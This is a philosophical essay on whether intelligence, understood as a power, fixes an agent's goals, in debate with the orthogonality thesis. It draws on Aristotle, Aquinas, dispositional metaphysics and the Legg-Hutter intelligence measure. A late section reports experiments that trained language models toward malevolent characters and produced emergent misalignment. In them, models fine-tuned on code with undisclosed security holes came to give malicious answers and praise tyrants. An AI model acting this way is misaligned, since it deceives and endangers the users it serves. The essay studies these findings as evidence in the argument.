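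The older theory defined goals by patterns of successful behaviour, so it had trouble with failure. A missile that chases a decoy still has the goal of destroying its target. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing ever comes out. Its crouching fits the hypothesis that it is after a bird just as well as the hypothesis that it is after a mouse.

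Tugby shows that revising the theory to appeal to what the cat would do if a mouse appeared runs into the problems that finks and masks cause for dispositions. Suppose that, the moment a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon and the cat would forget the mouse. The cat is still waiting for a mouse, even though it wouldn't go for one. It would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it isn't waiting for cream. Adding "provided that the cat's goal does not change" uses the notion of a goal, which the theory was supposed to explain.

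His solution is to treat the power as basic. A power is directed toward its manifestation whether or not the manifestation ever occurs, so a system can have a goal it always fails to reach, just as salt can be soluble without ever getting wet. The system's goal is whatever its plastic and persistent powers are directed toward. Facts about what it would do in other circumstances follow from its having those powers and don't constitute the goal.

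This works well for the missile, which does one thing, but less well for the cat. While it crouches, a cat has plastic and persistent powers to catch mice, to catch birds and to get at cream. If its goals are whatever those powers are directed toward, Scheffler's question arises again. Tugby does distinguish latent goal-directedness, as in a missile sitting in its bay, from the active kind that the missile has after launch, so he could say that only the mouse-catching power is active. But he would then have to explain what makes the crouching an exercise of that power and not of the bird-catching one, and the obvious answer is that the cat wants a mouse. In that case, the cat's desire explains which power it is exercising, whereas premise (2) requires the reverse.

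### Kidneys and people

Even if Tugby has correctly identified the goals of systems, a system can be part of something that does not share its goal. Healthy kidneys moderate the water in the blood in a plastic and persistent way, so on his account they have a goal, but the person they belong to may not have it. Most people who have ever lived knew little about what kidneys do, and a hunger striker who also refuses water is acting against what his kidneys work to maintain.

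The gap between directedness and goals exists for whole organisms as well as for their parts. According to Tugby, biologists seem to agree to some extent that an organism's overall goal is fitness, meaning survival and perhaps reproduction. A celibate monk is an organism with that goal, yet he does not want children. His body may be directed toward reproduction just as the theory describes, without this settling anything about his final goals.

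A power's end becomes a person's goal when her beliefs and plans serve it and she finds new ways to reach it when old ones fail. Suppose a woman whose kidneys are failing learns what they are for, changes her diet, goes for treatment, and looks for a donor when the treatment stops working. Regulating her blood is now one of her goals, though she probably wants it as a means to staying alive. For it to be a final goal, she would have to want it even if it did nothing else for her. The objector also needs it to be impossible for anyone to have the power without wanting its end in this way. Kidneys fail that condition, since they work well in people who have never thought about them.

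The objector may answer that intelligence differs from a kidney because an agent plans with it, so whatever it is directed toward is already involved in her planning. This removes one obstacle to counting that directedness as a goal. But a capacity that an agent uses in planning can still be directed toward outcomes she does not care about. A retired chess champion who is bored with the game may still be disposed to find the winning move whenever she looks at a board.

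Premise (2) looks true of desires. If a desire is a power to do whatever one thinks will bring about its object, then what a desire for paperclips is directed toward settles something the agent aims at. The premise is only that directedness *can* settle a bearer's aims, so desires might be enough to make it true. *Whimsical Desires* (2007), however, argues that one can want something without being disposed to do anything, and gives the example of desires that no action could help to fulfil. Even if desires are powers, the objector still has to show that intelligence is like a desire.

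### A thermostat with a dial

A thermostat shows the difference between a capacity that leaves its target open and a state that has one. Suppose that its dial runs from 5 to 30 degrees, and call the power to hold whatever temperature the dial shows H. (Some metaphysicians doubt that artefacts have powers in their own right, but the example requires only that H would have its profile by nature if it were one.) Let S*t* be the circumstance that the dial is at *t* and the room is warmer or colder than *t*, and let M*t* be the response of switching the heating off or on to bring the room to *t*. In the notation that essentialists use for powers, the claim about H is

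□∀x(Hx → for every *t* from 5 to 30, D(S*t*,M*t*)x)

With the dial at 20, the thermostat has H and is directed at 20 degrees. If someone turns the dial to 12, the thermostat keeps H but its target changes to 12 degrees. Since the same power goes with both targets, the nature of H cannot fix the target. Perhaps H does bring one aim with it, that the room should match the dial, but that aim is compatible with every setting.

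The philosopher Frederick Adams took the dial to represent the target, but Tugby doubts that something so simple literally represents anything. The argument is the same on either view, because the dial's position is a fact about the thermostat that is not part of H.

H does exclude something, since the thermostat cannot aim at 50 degrees. H seems a good example of specific indifference, because it is limited to a range and indifferent within it. An objector might appeal to Oderberg's remark that "a power to do anything whatsoever is not a power at all", which implies that if intelligence is a power, there must be something it is not a power to do. But that limit need not fall among goals. Salt's power to dissolve has limits, and none of them concerns who put the salt in the water or why. If there are goals that an intelligent agent cannot have, as there are temperatures missing from the dial,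 the objector has to say which they are and what rules them out.

A second thermostat has no dial, and its wiring makes it hold 20 degrees. Its power is a power to hold 20, so nothing with that power could be directed by it at 12. The objector needs intelligence to be like this second power, but she may not be able to tell by observation alone whether it is. If someone welded the first thermostat's dial at 20, it would behave exactly like the second, but the weld, not H, would explain why it always holds 20. Similarly, even if every intelligent creature we have met cared about some one thing, such as its own survival, their common history might have fixed that goal, as natural selection may have done for animals.

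### The doctor's two powers

A doctor knows how to heal people, and much of what she knows would also help her kill them. This is awkward for the view that powers ground goals, since the doctor would seem to have contrary goals. Tugby responds by distinguishing, as Barbara Vetter also does, between immediate powers and iterated powers, which are powers to acquire powers. He says that because the doctor is benevolent, she has an immediate power to heal but no immediate power to murder, although she has the physiology for it. She has an iterated power to murder, since she might gain the immediate power if she underwent a radical psychological change.

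In this example, the doctor's benevolence determines which power is immediate, and benevolence is at least partly a matter of what she wants. An objector who uses her immediate powers to explain her goals would therefore be arguing in a circle. One can also dispute this description of the doctor, since most people would probably say that she could murder a patient but won't. If so, she has both powers in the full sense but only one of the goals, so her powers don't determine her goals.

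The iterated power raises another worry for the objector. If the doctor did change, she might keep her medical knowledge and use it for something else. Competent doctors have committed murder. Some kinds of judgment may depend on caring about patients, so that a doctor who stopped caring would get worse at diagnosis. But that would be a claim about what medical skill consists of, and the distinction between immediate and iterated powers does not support it.

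### Goals that nobody can reach

The powers view might restrict which goals an agent can have in one narrow case, where the goal is impossible to achieve. The philosopher Douglas Ehring gives the example of Smith, who is trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Smith seems to have this goal, but if every goal depends on a power to bring it about, and nothing has a power to do the impossible, then he does not have it.

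Philosophers disagree about whether there are powers for the impossible. Vetter ties powers closely to possibility and denies that there are any. C. S. Jenkins and Daniel Nolan argue that many dispositions could never manifest. For example, a car might have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless plane, although no such plane could exist in our world.

Tugby's Platonism allows him to agree with Jenkins and Nolan about many cases. He thinks that being frictionless is a type that exists even though the laws of our world prevent anything from being frictionless, and that scientists reason about it and seem to reach true conclusions. If such types exist, a power can be directed toward them, and Smith's behaviour can be directed toward the type *travelling faster than light*.

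This does not extend to what is logically impossible. Tugby finds it hard to see how there could be a type that logic prevents anything from having, so someone trying to prove a mathematical conjecture that is necessarily false would have no type to be directed toward. He leaves open whether such a person has the goal. If they do, he says, we may have to accept a separate kind of goal-directedness that involves no corresponding power. One could confine this kind to intentional action, since people can intend what they mistakenly believe to be possible, but then the theory would no longer give a single account of goals.

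Giving up the single account seems more reasonable than denying the goal. For centuries people tried to construct, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them had been trying.

Even if one does draw that conclusion, it restricts the goals that agents can have without tying those goals to intelligence, because a goal that nobody can have, such as squaring the circle, is ruled out for dull and brilliant agents alike. This would be like removing a column from the grid of nine agents. The conclusion does not rule out an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, since some number of paperclips is always achievable.

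The view links goals to intelligence only in a stricter version, on which having a goal requires the ability to achieve it. Then someone with no mathematical ability could not have the goal of proving a difficult theorem, while a better mathematician could. This would restrict the goals available to agents of low intelligence, for whom Bostrom already allows exceptions. But the more an agent can bring about, the more goals it could have, and a superintelligence could have nearly all of them.

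## Intelligence as a power to reach any end

Someone can deny premise (3), that intelligence is by nature directed toward some ends and not others, and still accept nearly everything else the objector believes. She can agree that intelligence is a power but think it is only the power assumed in the grid of nine agents, the power to find means.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, describe something close to such a power. They treat intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they say that an intelligent agent does so when it is motivated to perform the task and conditions allow. In the notation for other powers, let I be some level of intelligence, W*g* the circumstance that an agent wants *g*, and A*g* the response of taking the best means to *g* that this much intelligence can find. Then

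□∀x(Ix → for every goal *g*, D(W*g*,A*g*)x)

An agent can have the power to reach a goal without having that goal, because wanting the goal is part of what triggers the power, just as a blow triggers the breaking of a fragile object.

Barack and Jaegle would think the formula too general. They argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, that it is particular to tasks, and that different agents' intelligence can't be compared on a common scale. If they are right, Bostrom's graph has no single axis for intelligence, and his thesis needs restating task by task. But that gives little support to (3), because even an accountant who is good only at accounts can use that skill to embezzle or to catch embezzlers.

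### Capacities for contraries

The idea that one capacity can be used for different ends goes back at least to Aristotle. In the *Metaphysics*, he contrasts heat, which can only heat things, with the art of medicine, which can produce both health and disease. He calls capacities like medicine rational because they depend on a rational account of their subject, and the same account explains both a thing and its absence.

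Aristotle then argues that a rational capacity needs something else to put it to use. A non-rational capacity has to act when it meets the right object in the right way, so a flame that touches dry straw burns it. If medicine worked like that, a doctor who met a patient would have to make the patient healthy and sick at once. That is impossible, so he concludes that desire or will must decide which effect the doctor produces.

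In the essentialist's notation, nothing can be disposed both to M when S and to do the contrary of M when S, at least if the dispositions always manifest when S occurs. The solution is to divide S into the case where the doctor wants to heal and the case where she wants to harm. This gives the formula for intelligence, restricted to two goals.

Aristotle adds that once the doctor has the desire and the patient is present, the doctor must act. He sees no need to say "if nothing external prevents it", because the capacity is only a capacity to act under certain conditions, which already exclude external hindrances. The absence of masks is therefore part of the triggering circumstance. But this leaves open what counts as a hindrance, so it is not obvious that he has avoided the difficulty about interference.

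An objector could also cite Aristotle's remark that medicine deals with health in virtue of its own nature and with disease only accidentally, which makes medicine sound like a capacity that favours one end. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) instead explains the remark by how health and disease are defined. On one ancient account, health is a due measure of the hot and wet elements in a living body. There are countless ways to fall short of this measure, and they have nothing else in common, so a doctor can define disease only by referring to health. This priority in definition doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, and even someone who used medicine to poison people would have to start from the account of health.

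The same paper rejects the usual reading of Aristotle, on which healing and harming are two exercises of one capacity. It argues that exercising medical knowledge is only contemplating what health or disease is. Desire starts the movement, and deliberation connects what the doctor knows with the change she wants to produce. As support, the paper cites Aristotle's observation in *De Anima* that people with medical knowledge may not heal, because something other than knowledge controls whether they act on it. On this reading, Aristotle is close to Hume on motivation.

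However, medicine is open to only two outcomes, while the orthogonality thesis concerns nearly every possible goal. Intelligence would have to be a wider capacity, perhaps the capacity to acquire and use arts like medicine, and the argument about the doctor doesn't show that this capacity is equally open. Grgić (2020) gives a reason for caution in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, arguing that Aristotle's rational powers explain only the arts and their exercise, not human rational action in general, and that exercises of the virtues of character follow a different pattern.

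### Cleverness

Cleverness, as Aristotle describes it in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is a better match for what Bostrom means by intelligence. It is the ability to do the things that lead to a goal we have set ourselves, and to reach it. Aristotle says cleverness deserves praise when the goal is noble and is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad.

Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom, which he thinks only good people can have. Reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is best, and he thinks wickedness gives people a false view of what is best. An objector could therefore say that real intelligence is practical wisdom, so no truly intelligent agent could have a wicked goal.

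Bostrom can answer that she has changed the subject, but Aristotle's account also has an internal problem. He says that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and virtue, and it is the virtue that excludes wicked goals. A wicked person can therefore be as clever as a wise one, and being wrong about what is best doesn't obviously make her worse at working out how to achieve her goals.

A better objection is that it may not be possible to separate finding means from setting ends so neatly. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that much deliberation is working out what would count as achieving an end that one grasps only vaguely at first. Before comparing flights, someone who wants an enjoyable holiday has to decide what an enjoyable holiday would be, and a clumsy thinker will do this badly.

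If that is right, planning well includes some shaping of ends, but the shaping starts from an end the agent already has. A paperclip maximiser would have to decide whether a bent staple counts as a paperclip, and a more intelligent one might decide this more sensibly, but doing so would not lead it toward caring about people.

### Beliefs and desires as partners

An essentialist can believe in necessary connections without thinking that beliefs and desires are necessarily connected to each other. Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) treats both states as dispositions, without any theory of powers. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that *p* is false. A desire that *p* tends to persist despite that perception, and it disposes her to bring *p* about. If you see that the kettle is empty, you stop believing that it's full, but if you want it to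 be full, you go to the tap.

Smith builds his argument for the Humean theory on this difference. To be motivated is to have a goal, to have a goal is to be in a state that disposes you to make the world fit it, and a state of that sort is a desire. An essentialist can accept all of this and add that a desire for *g* is a power. If B*a* is the circumstance of believing that action *a* is the best means to *g*, its profile is

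□∀x(W*g*x → for every action *a*, D(B*a*,*a*)x)

The desire belongs to the trigger of the power to plan, and the belief that planning produces belongs to the trigger of the desire.

C. B. Martin and John Heil's general account of powers fits this arrangement. They hold that a disposition manifests together with reciprocal partners, not in response to a trigger that merely sets it off. Marmodoro (2017), in *Aristotelian Powers at Work*, quotes Heil's example of salt dissolving in water. Heil sees no non-arbitrary way to decide which of the two has the disposition and which supplies the stimulus. Intelligence and desire may be partners in the same way. On this view, an action is equally the work of both, though it is natural to think of desire as an engine and intelligence as steering.

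Martin and Heil (1998), in *Rules and powers*, apply their account of dispositions to an old puzzle about how a finite person can follow a rule that covers endlessly many cases. They answer that she can have a disposition for partners she will never meet. For example, someone who can add is disposed to give the right sum for pairs of numbers that nobody will ever show her. Similarly, an intelligent agent could have the power to pursue goals that no agent will ever have.

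A circuit that Barack and Jaegle describe shows how parts can together have a disposition that none of them has alone. A battery, a wire and a socket are together disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in, but Barack and Jaegle find that no single part or pair of parts has this disposition. Similarly, an agent with great intelligence and a desire for paperclips may be disposed to turn a continent into paperclips, though neither its intelligence nor its desire has that disposition alone. If a buzzer replaced the socket, the same battery would help to make a noise instead.

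Marmodoro ties powers more closely to their partners, holding that fundamental powers depend on them for their existence as well as their activation. Intelligence is not a fundamental power, but if the same were true of it, there could be no intelligence without desires for it to work with. It would still not need any particular desires, just as the power to heat needs things that can get hot but not any particular kettle. Marmodoro even allows a power to exist without partners in the actual world, provided that it has them in some possible world with the same relevant physical laws.

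All this assumes that desires dispose people to act, but Galen Strawson denies that they must. *Whimsical Desires* discusses his charge that treating desires as inseparable from dispositions to public behaviour is "neobehaviourism". One could reply that a person with a desire would always bring about what she wants if she were able to. *Whimsical Desires* argues that with such broad triggering conditions, it will always make sense to ascribe a disposition. If Strawson is right, Smith's account doesn't cover every desire. But this doesn't help the objector, because a desire that doesn't dispose its owner to act is even less closely tied to her intelligence.

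### Some desire or a particular one

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, and part of a belief's role is to produce action in combination with desires. For example, the belief that it's raining makes people who want to stay dry take an umbrella. If this is part of what the belief is, then belief and desire are not wholly distinct, and Hume's dictum doesn't guarantee that they can vary independently. This should worry a follower of Lewis more than the theory of powers does, since Lewis was a functionalist.

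But two claims are easy to confuse here:

(a) □∀x(x has beliefs → there is some goal that x wants)

(b) There is some goal *g* such that □∀x(x has beliefs → x wants *g*)

The umbrella example supports (a) at most. It may not support even that, because a belief is defined by what it would do in combination with a desire, and someone too depressed to want anything might still believe that it's raining. And (b) doesn't follow from (a), just as it doesn't follow from everyone's having a mother that someone is everyone's mother. The objector needs (b), and the goal in (b) must conflict with caring only about paperclips.

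The same distinction matters for skills. In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter argue that abilities, unlike mere dispositions, seem to put the agent in control, and that existing accounts have neglected how people adapt when they exercise their abilities. A climber shifts her weight when a hold crumbles. She can adapt only if something counts as success, so she probably needs some aim to exercise an ability. But she uses the same ability whether she is climbing to reach the summit or to steal rare eggs from a nest.

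It is not settled whether abilities are dispositions. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, examines two proposals about which dispositions they might be, one from the free will debate and one from epistemology, and argues that neither works as a general account. If intelligence is an ability, describing it as a power to reach any end may therefore be too simple.

Lewis himself offers the objector a way to argue for something like (b). He held that many bizarre combinations of belief and desire would fit a person's behaviour as well as reasonable ones do, so correct interpretation has to favour the reasonable ones. In his example, we should credit people with a basic desire for long life, not a desire for long life with an exception for anyone born on a Monday. If such a principle is part of what makes it true that an agent has beliefs and desires, perhaps nothing could count as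 having only an absurd desire.

I think Lewis's principle gives the objector little support, because we use it to choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well. If a machine dismantled hospitals for their steel, refused every offer except wire, and did so for a century, its behaviour would be hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that it cares about people. The principle would affect which of several odd goals we attributed to it.

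Margaret Little's work suggests a more promising route. In *Virtue as Knowledge* (1997) she defends the view that a virtuous person's understanding of a situation can itself motivate, so that nobody could have that understanding and be unmoved. Humeans reply that belief and desire are modally separable, meaning that for any belief, we can conceive of someone who has it but lacks the matching desire. Little answers that this assumes what is in dispute. Belief and desire may be different properties, and some beliefs may occur without any matching desire, but it doesn't follow that every belief can. If a Humean describes a callous man who sees a child's distress exactly as a kind woman does, Little can deny that he sees it the same way.

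If she is right, a paperclip maximiser would lack a form of understanding that kind people have. This would matter to the orthogonality thesis if this lack made the machine worse at planning, for instance because it couldn't predict what people would find cruel. But predicting this seems to require a good model of people's concern, without having to share it. Confidence tricksters, for example, can be very good at anticipating what will move their victims.

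### Powers over one's own dispositions

In his writing on human agency, Brian Ellis holds that people have meta-causal powers, which are powers to change their own dispositions. Salt has no power to change its solubility, but a man with a bad temper can train himself to leave the room when he gets angry, and after a few years he may no longer get angry so easily.

If intelligence includes the power to change one's own dispositions, an intelligent agent's goals are partly under its control. This may not count against the orthogonality thesis, because that power appears to be another capacity for contraries. The same self-discipline that makes one person gentler can make another more ruthless, so something must determine how an agent uses it. If a further desire does, the agent's existing goals settle which new goals it acquires. If reasoning does so without any desire, then Sinhababu's claim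 that reasoning changes desires only by starting from desires is false of that agent, but the objector still has to show which goals such reasoning would lead to.

Ellis's power makes some goals less durable. For example, an agent that can rewrite itself and wants above all to have no wants will presumably remove that want too. Most goals are more durable because, as Bostrom argues, an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal unaltered.

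### Is reward an aim?

Computer scientists have tried to define intelligence so that it leaves goals open. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), start from the informal idea that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

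Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π,μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π,μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, so simpler environments count for more.

Suppose two environments each have K = 10, which gives each a weight of 1/1024. One gives reward for pulling the left lever and the other for pulling the right lever. An agent that learns which lever gives reward might get 0.9 in each environment, which adds 1.8/1024 to its score. An agent that always pulls the left lever gets 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, which adds 1/1024.

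An environment can attach reward to anything, but an agent scores well only if it also pursues whatever is rewarded. If the second agent has worked out which lever gives the reward but prefers the one on the left, its score stays the same. The formula therefore measures willingness to collect reward as well as ability. Every high scorer behaves as if it had one constant aim, to get more reward, much as the thermostat with a dial has the constant aim of matching the room to the dial.

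The best formal definition of intelligence depends only on behaviour, so it can't distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means. A paperclip maximiser that expected high scorers to receive factories would collect all the reward it could, but only to make more paperclips. The definition therefore doesn't support the objection that intelligence has reward as its end.

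One can also repair the formula by letting π*g* be the way a system behaves when its goal is *g*, letting V measure how far it achieves *g*, and adding up the results over goals as well as environments. The measure now fits the informal definition better, and a system with a high score is good at pursuing nearly anything. But this doesn't support the orthogonality thesis, because the repair assumes that one system can take on all these goals in turn.

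Even the original formula doesn't weight all goals equally. K depends on the programming language used to write the environments, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an awkward choice of language can give very strange agents nearly the highest possible score.

### Training one model toward contrary aims

The claim that a certain level of intelligence excludes a certain goal by nature is easier to refute than to prove. A single agent with both would refute it, but any number of intelligent agents without the goal would not prove it, because the goal might only be rare. Experiments on language models provide some evidence on both sides, though the models' "goals" are open to interpretation.

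Sharan Maiya and colleagues, in *Open Character Training* (2025), trained three openly available models toward each of eleven characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. They wrote a description of each character, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained the model on text in which it reflected on that character as its own. The training clearly changed which traits the models chose to express, and the new characters held up better against hostile prompts than characters that came from instructions alone. It had little or no effect on common tests of general ability.

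This comes close to the ideal experiment, since versions with opposing aims were made from the same starting model and given the same tests. If competence at this level brought benevolence with it, the malevolent versions should have been impossible to make, or at least noticeably less capable. But the models were small, and a character may not be a final goal. An objector can say that the network is only playing a part, as an actor does, and that the intelligence belongs to the network and not to the part. In that case the experiment shows that one competent system can act in the service of opposing aims, but not that it can have them.

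In a less direct experiment, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. With a more capable model, the rate was about 50 per cent.

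As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as a class on computer security. That copy showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour. Both copies learned to write insecure code, so the difference in their conduct can't come from that skill, and seems to come from what the examples implied about the assistant's purposes.

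This experiment is awkward for a simple picture of orthogonality in one respect. A narrow change in one kind of conduct also changed many others, and the model came to praise tyrants although nobody had trained it to. Aims in language models are apparently linked to one another, but premise (3) is about a link between aims and intelligence.

An earlier open model given the same sort of training often gave incoherent answers, which also hinted that bad aims damage competence. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) removed most of that damage by training on bad advice about subjects such as medicine instead of insecure code. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers were coherent, up from 67 per cent for the earlier model. Coherence is a low standard of competence, but the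 earlier damage evidently came from the training data and not from the aims.

The best evidence for the objector comes from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. To each outcome x they fitted an average utility m(x) and a variance s²(x), on the assumption that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / √(s²(x) + s²(y)))

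where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More capable models had more consistent preferences. For the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples that the researchers sampled were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The preferences of different models also became more similar as the models became more capable.

That is roughly what one would expect if intelligence brought certain aims with it, but also if large models learned from largely the same text, which is the explanation Mazeika and colleagues favour. They also retrained a model to move its preferences toward those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions, which suggests that the shared preferences are not fixed. The method may also exaggerate how definite the preferences are. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation*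 (2025), found that the results depended heavily on making the model choose, and changed when it could give a neutral answer.

None of these models was a superintelligence, so an objector can say that the connection between intelligence and aims appears only at some higher level. The experiments can't exclude that, but each time someone gives a more capable model a goal that intelligence was supposed to exclude, the proposed level has to rise. A better test would train models of increasing size toward contrary aims and measure how much ability they lose with each aim. If training toward malevolence reduced ability more as models grew, that would be some evidence for a connection. It would still be hard to tell whether the loss came from the nature of intelligence or from training text in which capable people are usually also decent.

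## Intelligence as a power directed toward truth or the good

The view that intelligence is a skill at reaching any end is coherent, but it could still be wrong. An objector who wants to defend premise (3), that intelligence is by nature directed toward some ends and not others, has to name an end that nothing intelligent could lack and show which goals that end rules out. Truth and the good are the oldest candidates. Philippa Foot and others have written about the flourishing of one's own kind, and Nick Land has proposed the growth of intelligence itself.

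### The good

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave probably the most careful argument that any mind must by nature want something. In *Whether there is will in God?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he starts from things that have no minds. Every natural thing, he writes, tends toward the form that suits it when it lacks that form, and rests in it when it has it. A being with an intellect has the same tendency toward whatever it understands as good. To seek the good and rest in it is to have a will, so everything with an intellect has a will. In another work, translated as *Of God and His Creatures*, he argues more briefly that a mind that understands good must, as such, will good.

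If Aquinas's argument works, nothing could understand what is good and be indifferent to all of it. But the orthogonality thesis is about agents that already have goals, and Aquinas has so far left open what those goals are.

Aquinas holds that the will wants happiness by nature. In *Question 82. The will*, he considers an objection that draws on Aristotle's view that rational capacities can produce contraries, as medicine can heal or harm. According to the objection, the will is a rational capacity, so it cannot by nature want any one thing. Aquinas replies that we choose means, but we don't choose to desire our last end. That desire is more like the intellect's acceptance of first principles. Nobody comes to accept that a statement and its denial can't both be true by weighing this against the alternatives, and nobody could weigh anything without accepting it. Similarly, unless the will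 wanted some end by nature, it would have no end to choose means for.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a capacity for contraries can't have a fixed end. It doesn't yet show that everyone has the same end, because chains of wanting one thing for the sake of another could all stop, but in different places. Aquinas takes up that question in the *Summa Theologiae*, where he discusses the last end of human life. He thinks all people want their own complete fulfilment but disagree about what it consists in, since some look for it in riches, some in pleasure and some in other things. He compares this to the way everybody likes what is sweet, but some like the sweetness of wine best and others the sweetness of honey.

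The formal end is fulfilment under that general description, and people seek it in different particular ends. Aquinas thinks that everyone necessarily wants the formal end, but he adds that even sinners want it and are only looking in the wrong place. One could describe a paperclip maximiser in the same way, as an agent that looks for its complete good in paperclips. Every agent in the grid of nine could therefore have the formal end, whatever its particular goal.

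The formal end might still exclude some goals. Aquinas says that the will can tend to nothing except under the aspect of good, which seems to rule out wanting a thing while seeing nothing good in it. But if being drawn to a thing is enough to see it as good, this rules out nothing. If seeing it as good also requires a concept of goodness, then a paperclip maximiser without that concept has no will in Aquinas's sense, but it would still plan and make paperclips.

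Aquinas's claim that everyone wants *their own* fulfilment might be more useful. He distinguishes the thing someone wants from the getting of it. A miser's end can mean either money or the possession of money, and happiness is an end in the second sense. But a maximiser that would melt itself down for a few more paperclips doesn't want to get anything. If happiness has to be a state of the agent, then no such maximiser is possible, but neither is a benevolent machine that would destroy itself to save a child. If the mere existence of paperclips can count as the maximiser's happiness, then "happiness" just means whatever an agent wants most.

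In *The Rationalist of Aquino*, Kristinsson reads Aquinas in the same permissive way. He writes that the will necessarily has the good in general as its object, but that this does not make any particular object necessary, and the will keeps a "free range" among the things that can look good from some point of view. Aquinas's reason is that every particular good lacks something, so one can always refuse it for that reason.

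### Whether a better mind would find the right good

The objector needs a stronger reading, on which the happiness of every intelligent being consists in the same thing and intelligence leads to it.

Aquinas argues that human happiness consists in one thing, and he begins by ruling out other candidates. Food and clothing exist to support human life, and people want money to buy such things, so neither can be what life is for. Honour is only a sign of an excellence a person already has. Fame is often undeserved. Power can serve good or evil, whereas happiness is incompatible with evil. The same reasoning would presumably rule out paperclips, since their purpose is to hold paper.

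These arguments are meant to show that the miser is mistaken, and they give no reason to think that misers are impossible. Aquinas remarks that many fools care only about what money can buy. He also relies on the place money and clothing have in human life. A paperclip maximiser doesn't want paperclips for holding paper, so pointing out that this is their purpose would not show that it has confused a means with an end.

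The stronger reading also claims that intelligence leads to the right end, and here the objector can use Aquinas's view that the intellect presents the will with its object. A better intellect might then present better objects. In the question on the will, Aquinas says that someone can doubt a theorem until she sees the proof, and then she has to accept it. In the same way, some things, above all God, have a necessary connection with happiness, but they don't bind the will of a person who hasn't seen that connection with certainty. He holds that anyone who saw God's essence would necessarily love God.

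At that limit of knowledge, intelligence and goals would no longer vary freely. But Aquinas holds that no created mind can reach the limit by its natural powers, however great, because seeing God's essence requires God's grace. So greater skill at planning would not bring an agent any closer. He also thinks that people short of the limit can sin from deliberate malice, choosing what they know to be evil. Kristinsson argues that this is compatible with the view that the will follows the intellect's judgment, though he finds the two hard to reconcile. If Aquinas is right about malice, understanding the good is not enough to make someone choose it.

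An objector who leaves out the theology needs a replacement for the vision of God, perhaps a truth about value that any sufficiently able planner would discover and be moved by. Bostrom's replies apply here, since the planner might lack the faculty for grasping such a truth, or might have other desires strong enough to override it.

Some defenders of powers give a further reason for doubt. Anjum, Lie and Mumford, in *Dispositions and Ethics*, suggest that value is a joint manifestation of powers in objects and powers in those who perceive them. Value would then resemble sweetness, which depends on the tongue as well as the honey. An agent without the right perceptual powers could know all the chemistry of honey and the physiology of tongues without ever tasting sweetness. If value is like that, there is little reason to expect all highly intelligent agents to value the same things, because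 they may differ in what they can perceive.

### Two senses of the word

Recent Catholic writing on AI draws heavily on Aquinas. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, accepts something like premise (3) for human beings. According to the note, human intelligence involves "an orientation toward the True and the Good" and is much more than an ability to perform tasks. It belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with other people.

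The Vatican takes nearly the opposite view of machine intelligence. It notes that AI researchers define intelligence by function, and it warns against assuming that the word means the same thing for people and machines. It adds that people can direct an AI system toward good or bad ends, and that however the system learns, it ultimately pursues goals that humans have assigned to it. Bostrom could agree with most of this. The Vatican accepts the objector's premise (3) but rejects her premise (4), that people and machines share one power of intelligence.

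Aquinas draws a distinction that fits this division. A rational being moves itself toward an end that it knows, while a thing without reason tends toward an end because something else directs it, as an archer aims an arrow. In the Vatican's account, an AI system is like the arrow, though far more complex, because others set its ends.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on artificial intelligence, Leo XIV (2026) also refuses to equate the two kinds of intelligence. He writes that AI systems often surpass people in speed and computing capacity but have no moral conscience and don't judge good and evil. He adds that developers "cultivate" current systems more than they build them, since they create a framework in which the intelligence grows and don't design every detail. This makes the arrow a less apt comparison, because an archer knows what she is aiming at, while a developer may not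 know which ends a system has picked up in training. The system's intelligence need not have supplied those ends, since they could equally have come from the training data. The Vatican's note warns that people may lose the ability to ensure that such systems serve human purposes, a worry that would make little sense if intelligence of this kind always brought good ends with it.

### Truth

Truth may be a better candidate than the good, because any planner needs something like beliefs, and beliefs seem to have a built-in connection with truth. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that beliefs aim at truth, and used this to explain why nobody can believe things at will. You can open an umbrella because someone offers you money to do it, but you can't believe that it's raining for that reason, because you would know that you had formed the belief without regard to whether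 it was true.

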